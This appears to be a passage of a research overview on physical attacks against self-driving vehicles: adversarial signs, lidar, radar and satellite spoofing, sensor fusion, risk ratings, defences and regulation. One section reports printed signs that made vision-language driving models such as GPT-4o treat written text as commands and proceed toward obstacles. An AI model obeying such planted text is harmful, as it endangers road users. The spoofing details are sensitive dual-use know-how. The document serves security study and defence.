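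"Success" in this study also refers to what the car displays, but a vehicle that brakes for signs must detect the sign while it can still stop. At 50 km/h, that means at least 21 metres away, even with very hard braking. Against a known research model, the 2018 attack hid the sign in almost every frame between 20 and 30 metres, but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Wang and colleagues' measure counts a detection at 7 metres as a failed attack, although a car relying on its camera alone would by then be too close to stop at the line.

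### False signs from image generators

Appearing attacks have improved since that study. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that look like street art or a logo but that a detector classifies as the attacker's chosen sign. Two of the researchers also worked on the four-car study.

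In outdoor video taken from up to 30 metres away, the pictures fooled research detectors in 83.3 per cent of frames on average. False speed limits worked in over 96 per cent of frames in sun, cloud and darkness. False stop signs worked in 85.4 per cent in sunshine but only 47.8 per cent at night. The pictures also transferred between detectors much better than older pictures did. In a digital comparison across eight detectors, the new method averaged 82.7 per cent. An older attack averaged 17 per cent, although it scored 98.6 per cent on the model its designers had used.

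Ma and colleagues also tested two production cars, driving each past the pictures ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon. The dashboards showed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning in 97 per cent of passes. This is the strongest evidence so far that false signs can fool cars on sale, and it fits the prediction that memory helps appearing attacks. But an observer in the back seat recorded only what the screens showed, not whether either car slowed down. The team did not test a false stop sign on these cars because one could not recognise stop signs.

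The evidence that such a picture can stop a vehicle comes from simulation. In ten simulated approaches, an automated car stopped unnecessarily every time for the new picture and never for the older ones. It recognised the older pictures only at short range, too late to affect its decision. A single late detection may therefore make a sign appear on the dashboard without changing how the car drives.

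Hiding attacks can also fool the detector without changing how the vehicle drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused over 70 per cent misdetection had no effect on a complete driving system. The paper argues for hardware tests in which the vehicle reacts to what it detects.

People would often notice the pictures, too. Ma and colleagues showed images to 121 participants, and only 21 per cent thought the new pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for a genuine one. But only 41 per cent thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, though that is a higher share than for most earlier attacks.

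### Written signs that work as commands

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. These models can read almost any sign, including one that nobody anticipated in training, but they may also treat what they read as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) exploited this with ordinary-language signs designed to make the model choose an unsafe action.

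Their first driving test used still images and DriveLM, a research system in which a model answers a series of questions about a scene before choosing an action. On images that they had not used to design the signs, GPT-4o chose the attacker's unsafe action 82 per cent of the time with a sign and 2 per cent without one. InternVL, a smaller open model, chose it 51 per cent of the time with a sign and 33 per cent without one, so much of its apparent vulnerability was ordinary error.

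In the second test, one small robotic vehicle blocked another's path. The researchers printed the signs, photographed the scene with the blocked vehicle's camera in different light, and recorded whether the model's command was to stop or proceed. GPT-4o's command was to proceed in 88 per cent of cases with the sign on the obstacle, 93 per cent with the sign beside it and 4 per cent without a sign. The corresponding figures for InternVL were 54, 42 and 17 per cent. In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the risk of a collision but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to continue.

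Burbano and colleagues did not test a production car, and both models date from 2024. Simple signs failed in some of their trials, so an order on a piece of card will not work reliably. A vehicle could also have separate collision-avoidance software that brakes for an obstacle whatever the language model recommends.

The weakness also affects vision-language models outside driving. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text in images reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 per cent. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, found that vulnerability varies substantially between models, so a result for GPT-4o is weak evidence about the model in a particular car. Text can also do harm without giving an order. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*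 (2026) studies words in a scene that trigger excessive reasoning and slow a robot's response, which would be dangerous in a car with less than a second to react.

The vehicle has to work out who probably put a sign there and whether obeying it would be safe, as a human driver does on seeing a stranger by the road with a sign telling traffic to drive on through a crowded crossing. Better image recognition would not solve this command problem, because the model has usually read the sign correctly. Ignoring all unofficial text would be unsafe, because road crews put up temporary signs and a handwritten "bridge out" may be the only warning a driver gets.

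## False signals sent to lidar, cameras, radar and positioning

Sensor spoofing sends a sensor a false physical signal, so the measurement itself is wrong. This differs from putting stickers on a road sign, which the camera still records correctly. Researchers have used laser pulses to hide a pedestrian from a lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h, but a person was driving the car and the test did not involve its other sensors.

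### Changing the world or changing the measurement

*SoK* (2022), a survey of spoofing against robotic vehicles, notes that projected laser light, a specially shaped object and an object in a chosen place can all produce the same false points in lidar data. The lidar can then report a false obstacle, and software that receives only the points cannot tell what caused them.

A camera can photograph a cardboard box and a passer-by can remove it, but infrared pulses are invisible to people and leave nothing behind for an investigator to find.

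*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) examines how mirrors can mislead lidar. A lidar measures a pulse's travel time correctly but calculates position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. If a mirror reflects the pulse sideways to a lamp post, the lamp post appears in the data as an obstacle behind the mirror.

Each sensor depends on a physical assumption that an attacker can break. The effects and limits in this table come mainly from *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers.

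| Sensor | Assumption | What a false signal can do | What limits the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | A returning pulse is an echo of the lidar's own | Add, move or erase points | Distance and viewing angle; irregular pulse timing in newer lidars |
| Camera | The light on each row of pixels comes from the scene | Add shapes, distort colours, upset distance estimates | Aim and ambient light |
| Radar | An echo's delay and frequency come from a real object | Create an object, shift one or drown out its echo | Signal strength falls with distance; the signal must resemble the radar's own |
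| Satellite receiver | The broadcasts come from satellites | Shift the calculated position or time | Precision of metres at best; other sensors may contradict it |
| Motion sensors | Vibration comes from the vehicle's movement | Report false acceleration or rotation | Very short range; mounting and shielding |

### Why nanoseconds matter to lidar

A lidar turns a pulse's delay into a distance, so tiny timing errors matter:

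distance = speed of light × delay / 2

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and a lidar pulse has to reach an object and return, so a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. An error of 20 nanoseconds changes it by 3 metres. If a car is 30 metres ahead and the lidar accepts a false pulse after 67 nanoseconds instead of the true echo after 200, the car appears to be 10 metres away.

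An attacker who sends back each lidar pulse on receiving it cannot make an object appear closer than the attacking device, because the pulse has to reach the device first. To make an object appear closer, the attacker must predict when the lidar will fire next. Many newer lidars vary the interval between pulses, a feature manufacturers introduced to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another. If the interval varies unpredictably over 300 nanoseconds, the false point could appear anywhere within a 45-metre span.

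### From recorded data to a moving car

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) was the first study of whether false lidar points could deceive a complete perception program. The researchers tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Simple patterns such as a false wall failed because the team could cover only a narrow angle and Apollo's trained model did not recognise the result as an obstacle. The team then searched for arrangements of points that exploited the model's weaknesses. With 60 false points, they created a phantom vehicle just ahead of the car in about 75 per cent of attempts on recorded street data.

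In Apollo's simulator, the phantom made the car's planned speed drop from 43 km/h to zero within a second. That requires a deceleration of about 12 m/s², well beyond the tyres' grip. The simulator had no physics engine and moved the car as planned, so the result shows a decision to brake hard but not how a real car would stop. The team also needed full access to Apollo's model and did not try to aim at a lidar on a moving car. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) soon followed with an attack that worked without knowledge of the model.

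Most of this early work used one lidar model from 2016. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine models. On the 2016 lidar, better equipment let them inject more than 6,000 points, enough to fake a convincing car without exploiting any weakness in the detector. They tried to inject points into seven of the lidars, but could create a chosen shape only on the 2016 model. The other six varied their timing, coded their pulses or fired several at once.

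The team then modelled the effect of irregular timing on five detectors and found that it cut the average success rate of false cars from 80–100 per cent to 16–34 per cent. Training data also made a large difference. One detector design still detected the false car every time when trained on the nuScenes dataset, because that version would report a vehicle from as few as ten points. This sensitivity helps a detector find distant cars, but it also makes false ones easier to create.

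Irregular timing is less effective against hiding attacks, because the attacker does not need to place points precisely. If false pulses arrive faster than the lidar fires, nearly every measurement in that direction picks one up, and the points scatter to random distances. In a physical test, Sato and colleagues made five real cars disappear from Apollo's lidar detector for more than ten seconds. In their modelling, irregular timing reduced the average success of hiding by 35 per cent and pulse coding by 63 per cent.

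*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that the scattered points are close to random noise and have no structure that software could use to recover the scene. A car might still detect the noise and slow down, but it could not identify what was ahead.

### The test at 60 km/h

In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, much the same team, tested the attack on a private road (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*). They automatically aimed false signals from the roadside at the lidar on an approaching car, starting when it was about 110 metres away. A pedestrian stood beside the lane. They reported success rates of at least 96 per cent until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, which is the braking distance from 60 km/h, excluding reaction time.

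That figure applies to one of the two newer lidars tested on the road. The other used pulse coding and required a more complex attack. The table counts an attack as successful if the detector missed the pedestrian. A detector can also miss a pedestrian without any attack, so the table shows the miss rate in ordinary conditions next to the results at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Lidar without pulse coding: missed under attack | Missed without attack | Lidar with pulse coding: missed under attack | Missed without attack |
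|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop, allowing for a half-second delay before braking. The attack on the first lidar hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was closer than that. On the second lidar, the attack clearly worked at long range but made no measurable difference between 20 and 30 metres, where the detector missed the pedestrian half the time even without the attack. The team attributes the attack's weaker effect at shorter range mainly to its own equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's pulses.

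A separate test used a small development vehicle driven by Autoware, another open-source program. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it hit the inflatable car at no more than 5 km/h. Sato and colleagues describe this as the first published collision of its kind with driving software in control. However, the vehicle carried an older lidar and found obstacles with a simple method of grouping lidar points. The team also acknowledges that commercial robotaxis may have their own countermeasures.

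Electromagnetic interference can disturb a lidar, as light can. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) showed that it can affect the receiving circuit, the internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam. Filtering out unwanted light would not stop this kind of attack.

Many vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each scan to a map or to earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) disrupted this process on a lidar-equipped robot during a long drive. Such attacks often failed in places with many distinctive features, where the software has more to match. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues raised the success rate in cities and indoors by changing the false points over time. They also found that checking the lidar against the vehicle's motion sensors could expose the attack.

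### Light, radio echoes and satellite signals

Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which records an image row by row, so a brief flash can brighten only some of the rows and leave a band across the picture. If a camera reads 1,000 rows in 20 milliseconds, with a very short exposure for each row, a 2-millisecond flash brightens about 100 rows. A lamp that flickers fast enough can produce these bands while its light looks steady to a person.

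Other attacks use light that people cannot see or that overwhelms the image. Zhang and colleagues describe laser light that makes a system misread traffic lights, infrared light that creates false detections, and strong light that causes errors in distance estimates. A projector can cast a picture onto a road or a vehicle, though this alters the scene rather than interfering with the sensor. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) cites an experiment in which a vehicle mistook projected traffic signs for real ones. The surrounding light affects how well all of these attacks work, and lasers must also stay on target.

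Sound can interfere with cameras too, by shaking the parts that stabilise the image. In one attack that Zhang and colleagues review, a printed pattern had no effect on the detector until sound blurred the picture, so an inspector who photographed the pattern and ran the photo through the detector would have found nothing wrong.

In radar, delaying an echo by 100 nanoseconds makes an object appear 15 metres farther away, and shifting the echo's frequency changes the object's apparent speed. The false distance and speed must also agree over time. If an object's distance falls by one metre every tenth of a second but its frequency shift indicates no movement, the mismatch is a good reason for the software to reject the object.

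An attacker can hide an object from radar by drowning out its echo with a strong signal at the receiver. To make a false object appear, or a real one appear in the wrong place, the attacker needs a signal that resembles the radar's own, but Zhang and colleagues note that its pattern can be estimated from earlier transmissions. Special reflective tags can also create false objects or hide real ones without transmitting anything.

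Satellite positioning signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. The receiver works out its distance to each satellite from the signal's one-way travel time, so a 10-nanosecond error in one signal changes that distance by 3 metres, nearly the width of a lane. To shift the car's calculated position, an attacker has to give the signals different delays that together match one plausible false position, because the receiver treats a delay shared by every signal as an error in its own clock.

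Gradual attacks are harder to detect than sudden ones. A position that jumps 50 metres sideways is obviously wrong, but one that drifts a few centimetres at a time may not trigger an alarm. Position errors can also corrupt data from other sensors. A lidar scan takes time, so some vehicles use satellite data to correct the points for the car's movement during the scan. Researchers have distorted lidar images by falsifying that data, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that the attack is practical because it requires the victim's own lidar image.

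### Do several sensors protect one another?

A false signal usually reaches only one type of sensor, so the others can outvote it. How much protection this gives depends on the voting rule. Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each report whether there is an obstacle, and all three normally detect a real one:

| The car accepts an obstacle if | Sensors to deceive to create a false one | Sensors to deceive to hide a real one |
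|---|---|---|
| any one sensor reports it | 1 | 3 |
| any two report it | 2 | 2 |
| all three report it | 3 | 1 |

Requiring more sensors to report an obstacle before the car accepts it as real makes false obstacles harder to create but real ones easier to hide, so no rule is best against both attacks. An attacker can deceive fewer sensors if one is already working poorly. For example, if the car needs two reports and the camera cannot see a pedestrian at night, deceiving the lidar alone is enough to hide the pedestrian.

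Most systems give more weight to whichever source appears more reliable. Suppose a car combines a satellite position with a typical error of 1 metre and a lidar position with a typical error of 0.1 metres. If it weights each by the inverse of its squared error, a false signal that shifts the satellite position by 3 metres moves the combined position by only 3 centimetres. On an open road with few landmarks, the lidar error might rise to 2 metres, and the same false signal would then move the combined position by 2.4 metres.

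Zhang and colleagues cite an attack in which researchers waited for moments when satellite data could override better sources, then shifted the calculated position far enough to take the vehicle off the road.

Fusion can also fail because the sensors measure different things. A camera can confirm a car's direction but has to infer its distance. If an attacker adds lidar points along the same line of sight, the camera still appears to agree with the lidar, even though the car's measured distance is now wrong. *Researchers successfully fool vehicle lidar systems* (Butcher, 2022) reported that engineers at Duke University had made objects seem nearer or farther away despite checks between sensors.

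Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, shaped an object so that fusion software, which combines camera and lidar data, would fail to detect it. They 3D-printed the object and recorded it with a real camera and lidar. The attack worked from different vehicle positions and transferred between fusion programs. It required no laser or precise timing, because both sensors measured the object correctly and the trained models misinterpreted it. However, the attacker must leave a solid object in the road, where people can see it.

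Adding more lidars may not help much. Sato and colleagues note that lidars on the same vehicle usually cover different areas to avoid interfering with one another, so only one may be watching a given pedestrian. They also call sensor fusion far from sufficient as a defence, partly because their attack succeeded against the Autoware driving software. That result is weak evidence about fusion, because the vehicle detected obstacles with lidar alone.

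Benchmark tests confirm that sensor fusion makes attacks on a single sensor harder. But Zhang and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, and researchers had tested only four of them against a system that combined sensors. The success rates of the other 55 are weak evidence of how well those attacks would work on a car that carries cameras, lidar and radar.

### One false obstacle, from pulse to brakes

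Cao, Zhou and colleagues' account of Apollo shows how a phantom car passes through the software. The lidar receives false pulses and reports a small cluster of points. Apollo first discards points that its map places off the road, so the phantom has to appear on the road. It then flattens the remaining points into a grid, which loses much of the height information.

A trained model estimates the probability that each grid cell belongs to an obstacle. The software groups the likely cells and draws a box around them. Because height information has been lost, the group can include reflections from the ground. In one successful attack, the software turned 20 false points into an obstacle of 283 points. If the car also uses cameras, the false obstacle must pass a comparison with their images at about this stage.

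The tracker then calculates the phantom's speed. It keeps a lost object for a short time, so a phantom that appears in most frames may look continuous. This also makes hiding attacks harder, because they must suppress a real object until the tracker drops it.

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways a phantom object can make a car brake. In the first, the phantom appears directly in front of the car and the planner brakes at once, but false objects within 5 metres are difficult to create against modern lidars and robust detectors. The second uses a moving phantom that appears farther away. In an invented example, a car is travelling at 14 metres a second when a phantom appears 25 metres ahead in the next lane. The phantom seems to be moving forward at 4 metres a second and drifting towards the car's lane at 1.5 metres a second. The prediction software calculates that in two seconds the phantom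 will have moved 3 metres sideways into the car's lane and be only 5 metres ahead.

In response to that forecast, the planner must brake the car at 2.5 m/s² to match the phantom's speed and keep a 5-metre gap. If the planner delays braking by a second to make the forecast more certain, the car must brake at 5 m/s², hard enough to surprise a driver following closely. To cause this braking, the attacker has to keep the false movement consistent over many frames, and earlier work found that misleading a predictor for six frames was much harder than for one.

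In a test of a simpler version of the whole chain, the researchers created a false wall in the Autoware vehicle's lidar data while it was driving at 15 km/h. The vehicle stopped in front of the wall and stayed there while the attack continued.

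## How likely attacks are and how well defences work

Researchers have deceived every main type of sensor on an automated vehicle, but that alone does not show how much deliberate attacks add to the danger on the road. An attacker also needs a motive, a way to reach the vehicle and enough knowledge of its software, and the attack must change how the vehicle drives. The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The easiest way to hide a stop sign is to remove it. Unlike most defences inside the image model, a check of the camera against a map protects against both removal and stickers.

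### From a deceived sensor to a dangerous vehicle

The argument that attacks make automated driving high-risk has five premises: attackers have access to what the sensors measure, they know the software, their attacks affect the whole vehicle, they have a motive, and they can attack on a large enough scale to matter.

Attackers can easily gain access to the inputs of a vehicle's sensors, since road signs stand unguarded beside public roads and cameras take in light from any source. Laser and radio attacks require suitable equipment and proximity to the car, but not physical contact with it.

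Knowledge of how a car works is harder to obtain, because manufacturers keep their sign-recognition software secret and nobody has found a general way to reconstruct it. Wang and colleagues therefore assumed an attacker without inside information, and only 2 of their 30 combinations worked. Secrecy protects a car less once anyone can buy one. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, include an attacker who studies a spare unit in a laboratory for as long as necessary, because a weakness shared by all units will also be in the victim's. The same reasoning applies to image recognition in cars on sale. Robotaxi software is harder to study because companies do not sell it. Written commands aimed at language models may need less knowledge, and The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* notes that the attack requires no access to the target's software.

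The evidence is weakest on how attacks affect the whole vehicle, because most experiments measured only a model's output or a dashboard display. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, argues that a car that misses an obscured stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake. That is often a good reason to expect no crash, but only if the car detects the traffic in time. If a parked van hides a cyclist until a car travelling at 50 km/h is 15 metres away, a half-second delay leaves 8 metres for braking, which is too short for a car on ordinary tyres to stop.

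*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020) lists financial gain, sabotage, revenge, outrage and fame among the motives for attacks. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This was a hostile act, but the protesters aimed to stop the vehicles and needed no knowledge of machine learning. Someone who wants to kill a particular person has more dependable methods than using a sticker to fool a vehicle's sensors.

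The number of cars an attack can affect depends on the type of attack. An altered sign can affect every passing car that runs the same software, whereas a laser has to stay aimed at one car. The sign works at only one junction, though, and a fleet operator that notices the first incident can reroute its cars. A false satellite signal can reach many receivers at once, but data from other sensors may conflict with it.

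Together, the premises suggest that attacks could plausibly cause severe harm in particular places, but they are not yet enough to predict frequent or widespread attacks. Driverless operation would be high-risk even without attacks, because ordinary errors can also kill.

### The absence of confirmed attacks

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone using an adversarial pattern or a false sensor signal to crash an automated vehicle on a public road. The closest events differ from such an attack in important ways. In 2024, for example, deliberate military interference with satellite signals made navigation apps in Israel place their users in Beirut, but automated cars were not the target.

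Wang and colleagues found evidence of camera-based sign recognition at 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States, so attackers have many potential targets. A sceptic can fairly argue that if attacking these systems were both easy and attractive, somebody would probably have caused a well-known crash by now.

Past records are a less reliable guide to attacks than to random faults, because attackers can change their behaviour. If no random faults occur in *n* kilometres, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/*n* per kilometre with 95 per cent confidence. This calculation assumes that the next kilometre will be like the previous ones. For attacks, that assumption fails if somebody publishes a working method or if driverless cars become a more attractive target.

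Breier and Hou show that publishing an attack on car electronics can make it much easier to repeat. They score the difficulty of using an electromagnetic pulse to defeat a check on a vehicle's software. The score is 27 points for the first attacker, but only 11 for somebody with the published procedure and a spare unit. That drop moves the attack from the lowest feasibility grade to the highest without any change to the car.

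Some attacks could go unrecognised. After a laser attack, the vehicle's log might show only that the lidar missed a pedestrian, which also happens without an attack. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence that attacks have not been a common cause of crashes, but weak evidence that none have happened or will happen.

### A sign-tampering case under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434 lets manufacturers assess attacks without a record of past ones. They identify what needs protection, describe the possible damage and rate its impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They then work out the paths an attacker could take and rate the feasibility of each from very low to high. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5 and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

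Suppose a driverless taxi relies on its camera to detect a stop sign. The damage scenario is that the taxi drives into the junction and hits a cyclist. This could kill her, so the impact is severe. The threat scenario is that somebody makes the taxi miss the sign.

One of the standard's example methods for rating feasibility adds points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the system, window of opportunity and equipment. A higher total means a more difficult attack. Up to 13 points is high feasibility, 14 to 19 is medium, 20 to 24 is low and 25 or more is very low. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces the standard's example risk matrix, in which a severe impact gives a risk value of 2 at very low feasibility and 5 at high feasibility.

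The points below are illustrative. Every row assumes public knowledge (0 points), easy access to the sign (1 point) and standard equipment (0 points).

| Attack path | Elapsed time | Expertise | Total | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New stickers, developed in up to six months | 17 | 6 (expert) | 24 | Low | 3 |
| New stickers, developed in up to a month | 4 | 6 (expert) | 11 | High | 5 |
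| Stickers copied from a published design that works on this taxi | 1 | 3 (proficient) | 5 | High | 5 |
| Covering or removing the sign | 0 | 0 (layman) | 1 | High | 5 |

The first two rows differ only in how long the work takes, which an outsider can hardly know. The risk value also depends on the method. A simpler method in the standard gives every attack that needs physical access a very low feasibility. Another uses a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Breier and Hou calculate that a physical attack can score at most 0.91 with this formula, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. Either method would give the stickers a risk value of 2 if an analyst classed them as a physical attack. That classification would be doubtful, because the attacker never touches the car, but it would mean that the same stickers could receive a 2, a 3 or a 5.

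None of the five factors measures an attacker's motive, so a risk value of 5 means that an attack could do severe damage with little effort, not that anyone is likely to carry it out.

### Altering a sign or removing it

The standard suggests rating a threat scenario by its most feasible attack path. Here that path is removing the sign, so the risk value would stay at 5 even if stickers couldn't fool the detector.

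Breier and Hou say that one attack path dominates another if it can cause at least as much damage and is no more demanding on any of the five factors. They also reviewed ten published attacks on car components. Seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four attacked a cryptographic calculation. Even skilled researchers often bypassed the strongest protection.

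Removing a road sign can also kill people in human-driven cars. In Florida in 1996, three teenagers died in a crash at a junction where the stop sign was missing. A jury convicted three people of manslaughter for taking the sign, though an appeal court later overturned the convictions.

Stickers have some advantages for an attacker over covering or removing a sign. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) observes that road users are likely to notice a covered sign eventually. An altered sign that people can still read might stay up for weeks, because it would endanger mainly automated vehicles and human drivers would have less reason to report it. Removing a sign also cannot make a car read "30" as "80". Stickers therefore best suit someone who wants to harm automated vehicles in particular, over a long period and unnoticed. Such a person would be more dangerous than a sign thief but is probably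 much rarer.

Both attacks become much harder if the taxi's map records the stop line and the taxi stops there regardless of what the camera detects. Breier and Hou call dominance "remediable" when a control within the system, such as this one, can remove the easier path. Temporary signs remain a problem because they may not be on the map.

### Why safety and security ratings do not add up to one figure

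ISO/SAE 21434 derives its impact rating criteria from ISO 26262, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026). The two standards' other scales measure different things. Exposure in ISO 26262 measures how often a situation occurs, while attack feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434 measures how much effort an attack takes. *Risk Assessment Graphs* notes that feasibility is not a computable probability. A risk value of 4 is not twice a risk value of 2, and adding either value to a crash rate per million kilometres would be meaningless.

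Attackers also undermine the assumption that failures are independent. If two sensors each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times, and their errors are independent, both will miss it once in a million times. That figure no longer applies if an attacker can deceive both at once. Breier and Hou cite a similar problem in computer chips. Some microcontrollers certified to ASIL D run the same instructions on two processor cores and compare the results, yet researchers have shown that they are vulnerable to deliberately induced faults.

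Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, take the opposite approach and put accidents and attacks on one scale. They weight the estimated damage in each scenario by the scenario's likelihood. In simplified form, the expected damage is:

*p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + … + *pₙdₙ*

Here *p* is the probability of a scenario and *d* is its average damage. Suppose a car meets a snow-covered sign on one trip in 1,000, and the average damage is 0.001 on some agreed scale. Suppose also that an attack causes an average damage of 0.5. If attacks occur on one trip in a million, they account for a third of the total expected damage. If they occur on one trip in a billion, they account for about 0.05%. The formula can show how common attacks would have to be to matter, but it can't supply their probability.

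An attacker's effort is difficult to express as one number. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) report that tampering with half the training images for a German road-sign classifier reduced its accuracy from 94 to 6 per cent. The attack took 21 steps, 1,037 seconds and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, and they found no sound way to combine these figures.

### Defences inside the image model

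Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images. In 2017, a team led by Aleksander Madry at MIT tried this on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from about 95 to 87 per cent. When an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the adversarially trained model was right about 46 per cent of the time, while an ordinary model was almost always wrong.

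Each training step required seven extra calculations to find a damaging change, so training took roughly eight times as much computation. The protection is strongest against the kind of change used in training. A model trained to resist faint changes across a whole image may still fail when someone puts a bold sticker on a sign.

Certified robustness replaces the test with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. One technique, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If a share *p* of all noisy copies gets the winning label, that label is safe against any change smaller than:

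*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 97.7 per cent, *R* is 0.5.

In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter could guarantee correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of the test images from ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Turning one pixel from black to white changes its three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.7, so the guarantee does not cover even one fully changed pixel. Certifying each image also took 100,000 noisy copies, far too many for a car that processes ten images a second.

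Some defences guarantee correct answers against stickers for a share of images. In 2022, Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal achieved this for 62 per cent of ImageNet test images, against any square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. Their method hides different parts of the image in turn and compares the model's answers, so it needs many runs of the model. The guarantee assumes a single patch, but the 2017 stop-sign attack used several stickers.

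Defences without such guarantees have a poor record against attackers who know how they work. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven worked mainly by disrupting the calculation that attackers use to find a damaging change to an image. New attacks that allowed for this broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Two years later, Carlini and other colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they had selected, although the designers had tried to test them against informed attackers. Testing a defence only against old attacks therefore does not show that it can resist somebody who studies it. Both studies tested image models, not vehicles, and newer defences may do better.

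### Defences in the rest of the vehicle

Lidar makers can protect the measurement by varying the timing of the pulses or giving them a code. Both measures made spoofing harder in Sato and colleagues' studies, but irregular timing was much less effective against attacks that hide objects. A more complex attack still hid a pedestrian from a coded lidar at long range.

Consistency checks flag objects that behave impossibly or that only one sensor detects. The checks take time that the car may need for braking, and an attacker who knows how they work can try to design an attack that passes them.

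A map check works on permanent signs whatever has happened to them, but someone has to keep the map current. If the map is out of date, the car may stop where a sign has been removed. This is inconvenient and can cause a rear-end collision, but it is usually less dangerous than missing a real sign.

When a car's sources of evidence conflict, it can slow down before determining which is right. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h, for example, cuts its stopping distance from about 31 metres to 13. But if each of 3,000 taxis passes 200 signs a day and the check for conflicts raises a false alarm at one sign in 1,000, the fleet will slow down unnecessarily 600 times a day. An attacker could also create conflicts on purpose to hold up traffic.

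If attacks are rare, nearly all alarms will have innocent causes. Many of these causes, such as snow on a sign or an outdated map, are still good reasons to slow down. Map checks and cautious driving can therefore be worthwhile for handling ordinary errors alone, whereas much of the case for adversarial training depends on attacks that may never happen.

### What UN Regulation 155 and the AI Act require

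UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of type-approval in countries that apply it. The manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system, and the certificate lasts at most three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must assess the risks exhaustively, add proportionate protections and test whether they work. It must also monitor vehicles in service for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that these requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434.

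The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite messages, interference with sensors and manipulation of the data they collect. A supplement in force since January 2024 improved the explanations and examples for spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The list omits altered road signs and adversarial examples, though manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include them. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", so a manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a public sign is not such a threat.

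Some of the listed protections also fit sensors poorly. To guard against spoofed messages, the vehicle must verify that the messages it receives are authentic and intact. Digital signatures can help verify messages, but not sunlight reflected from a stop sign. UNECE's suggestion for manipulated data, to compare different sources of information, is more useful for sensors.

The AI Act is more explicit about trained models. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples. Article 15 does not bind car makers directly because the Act has an exception for vehicles.

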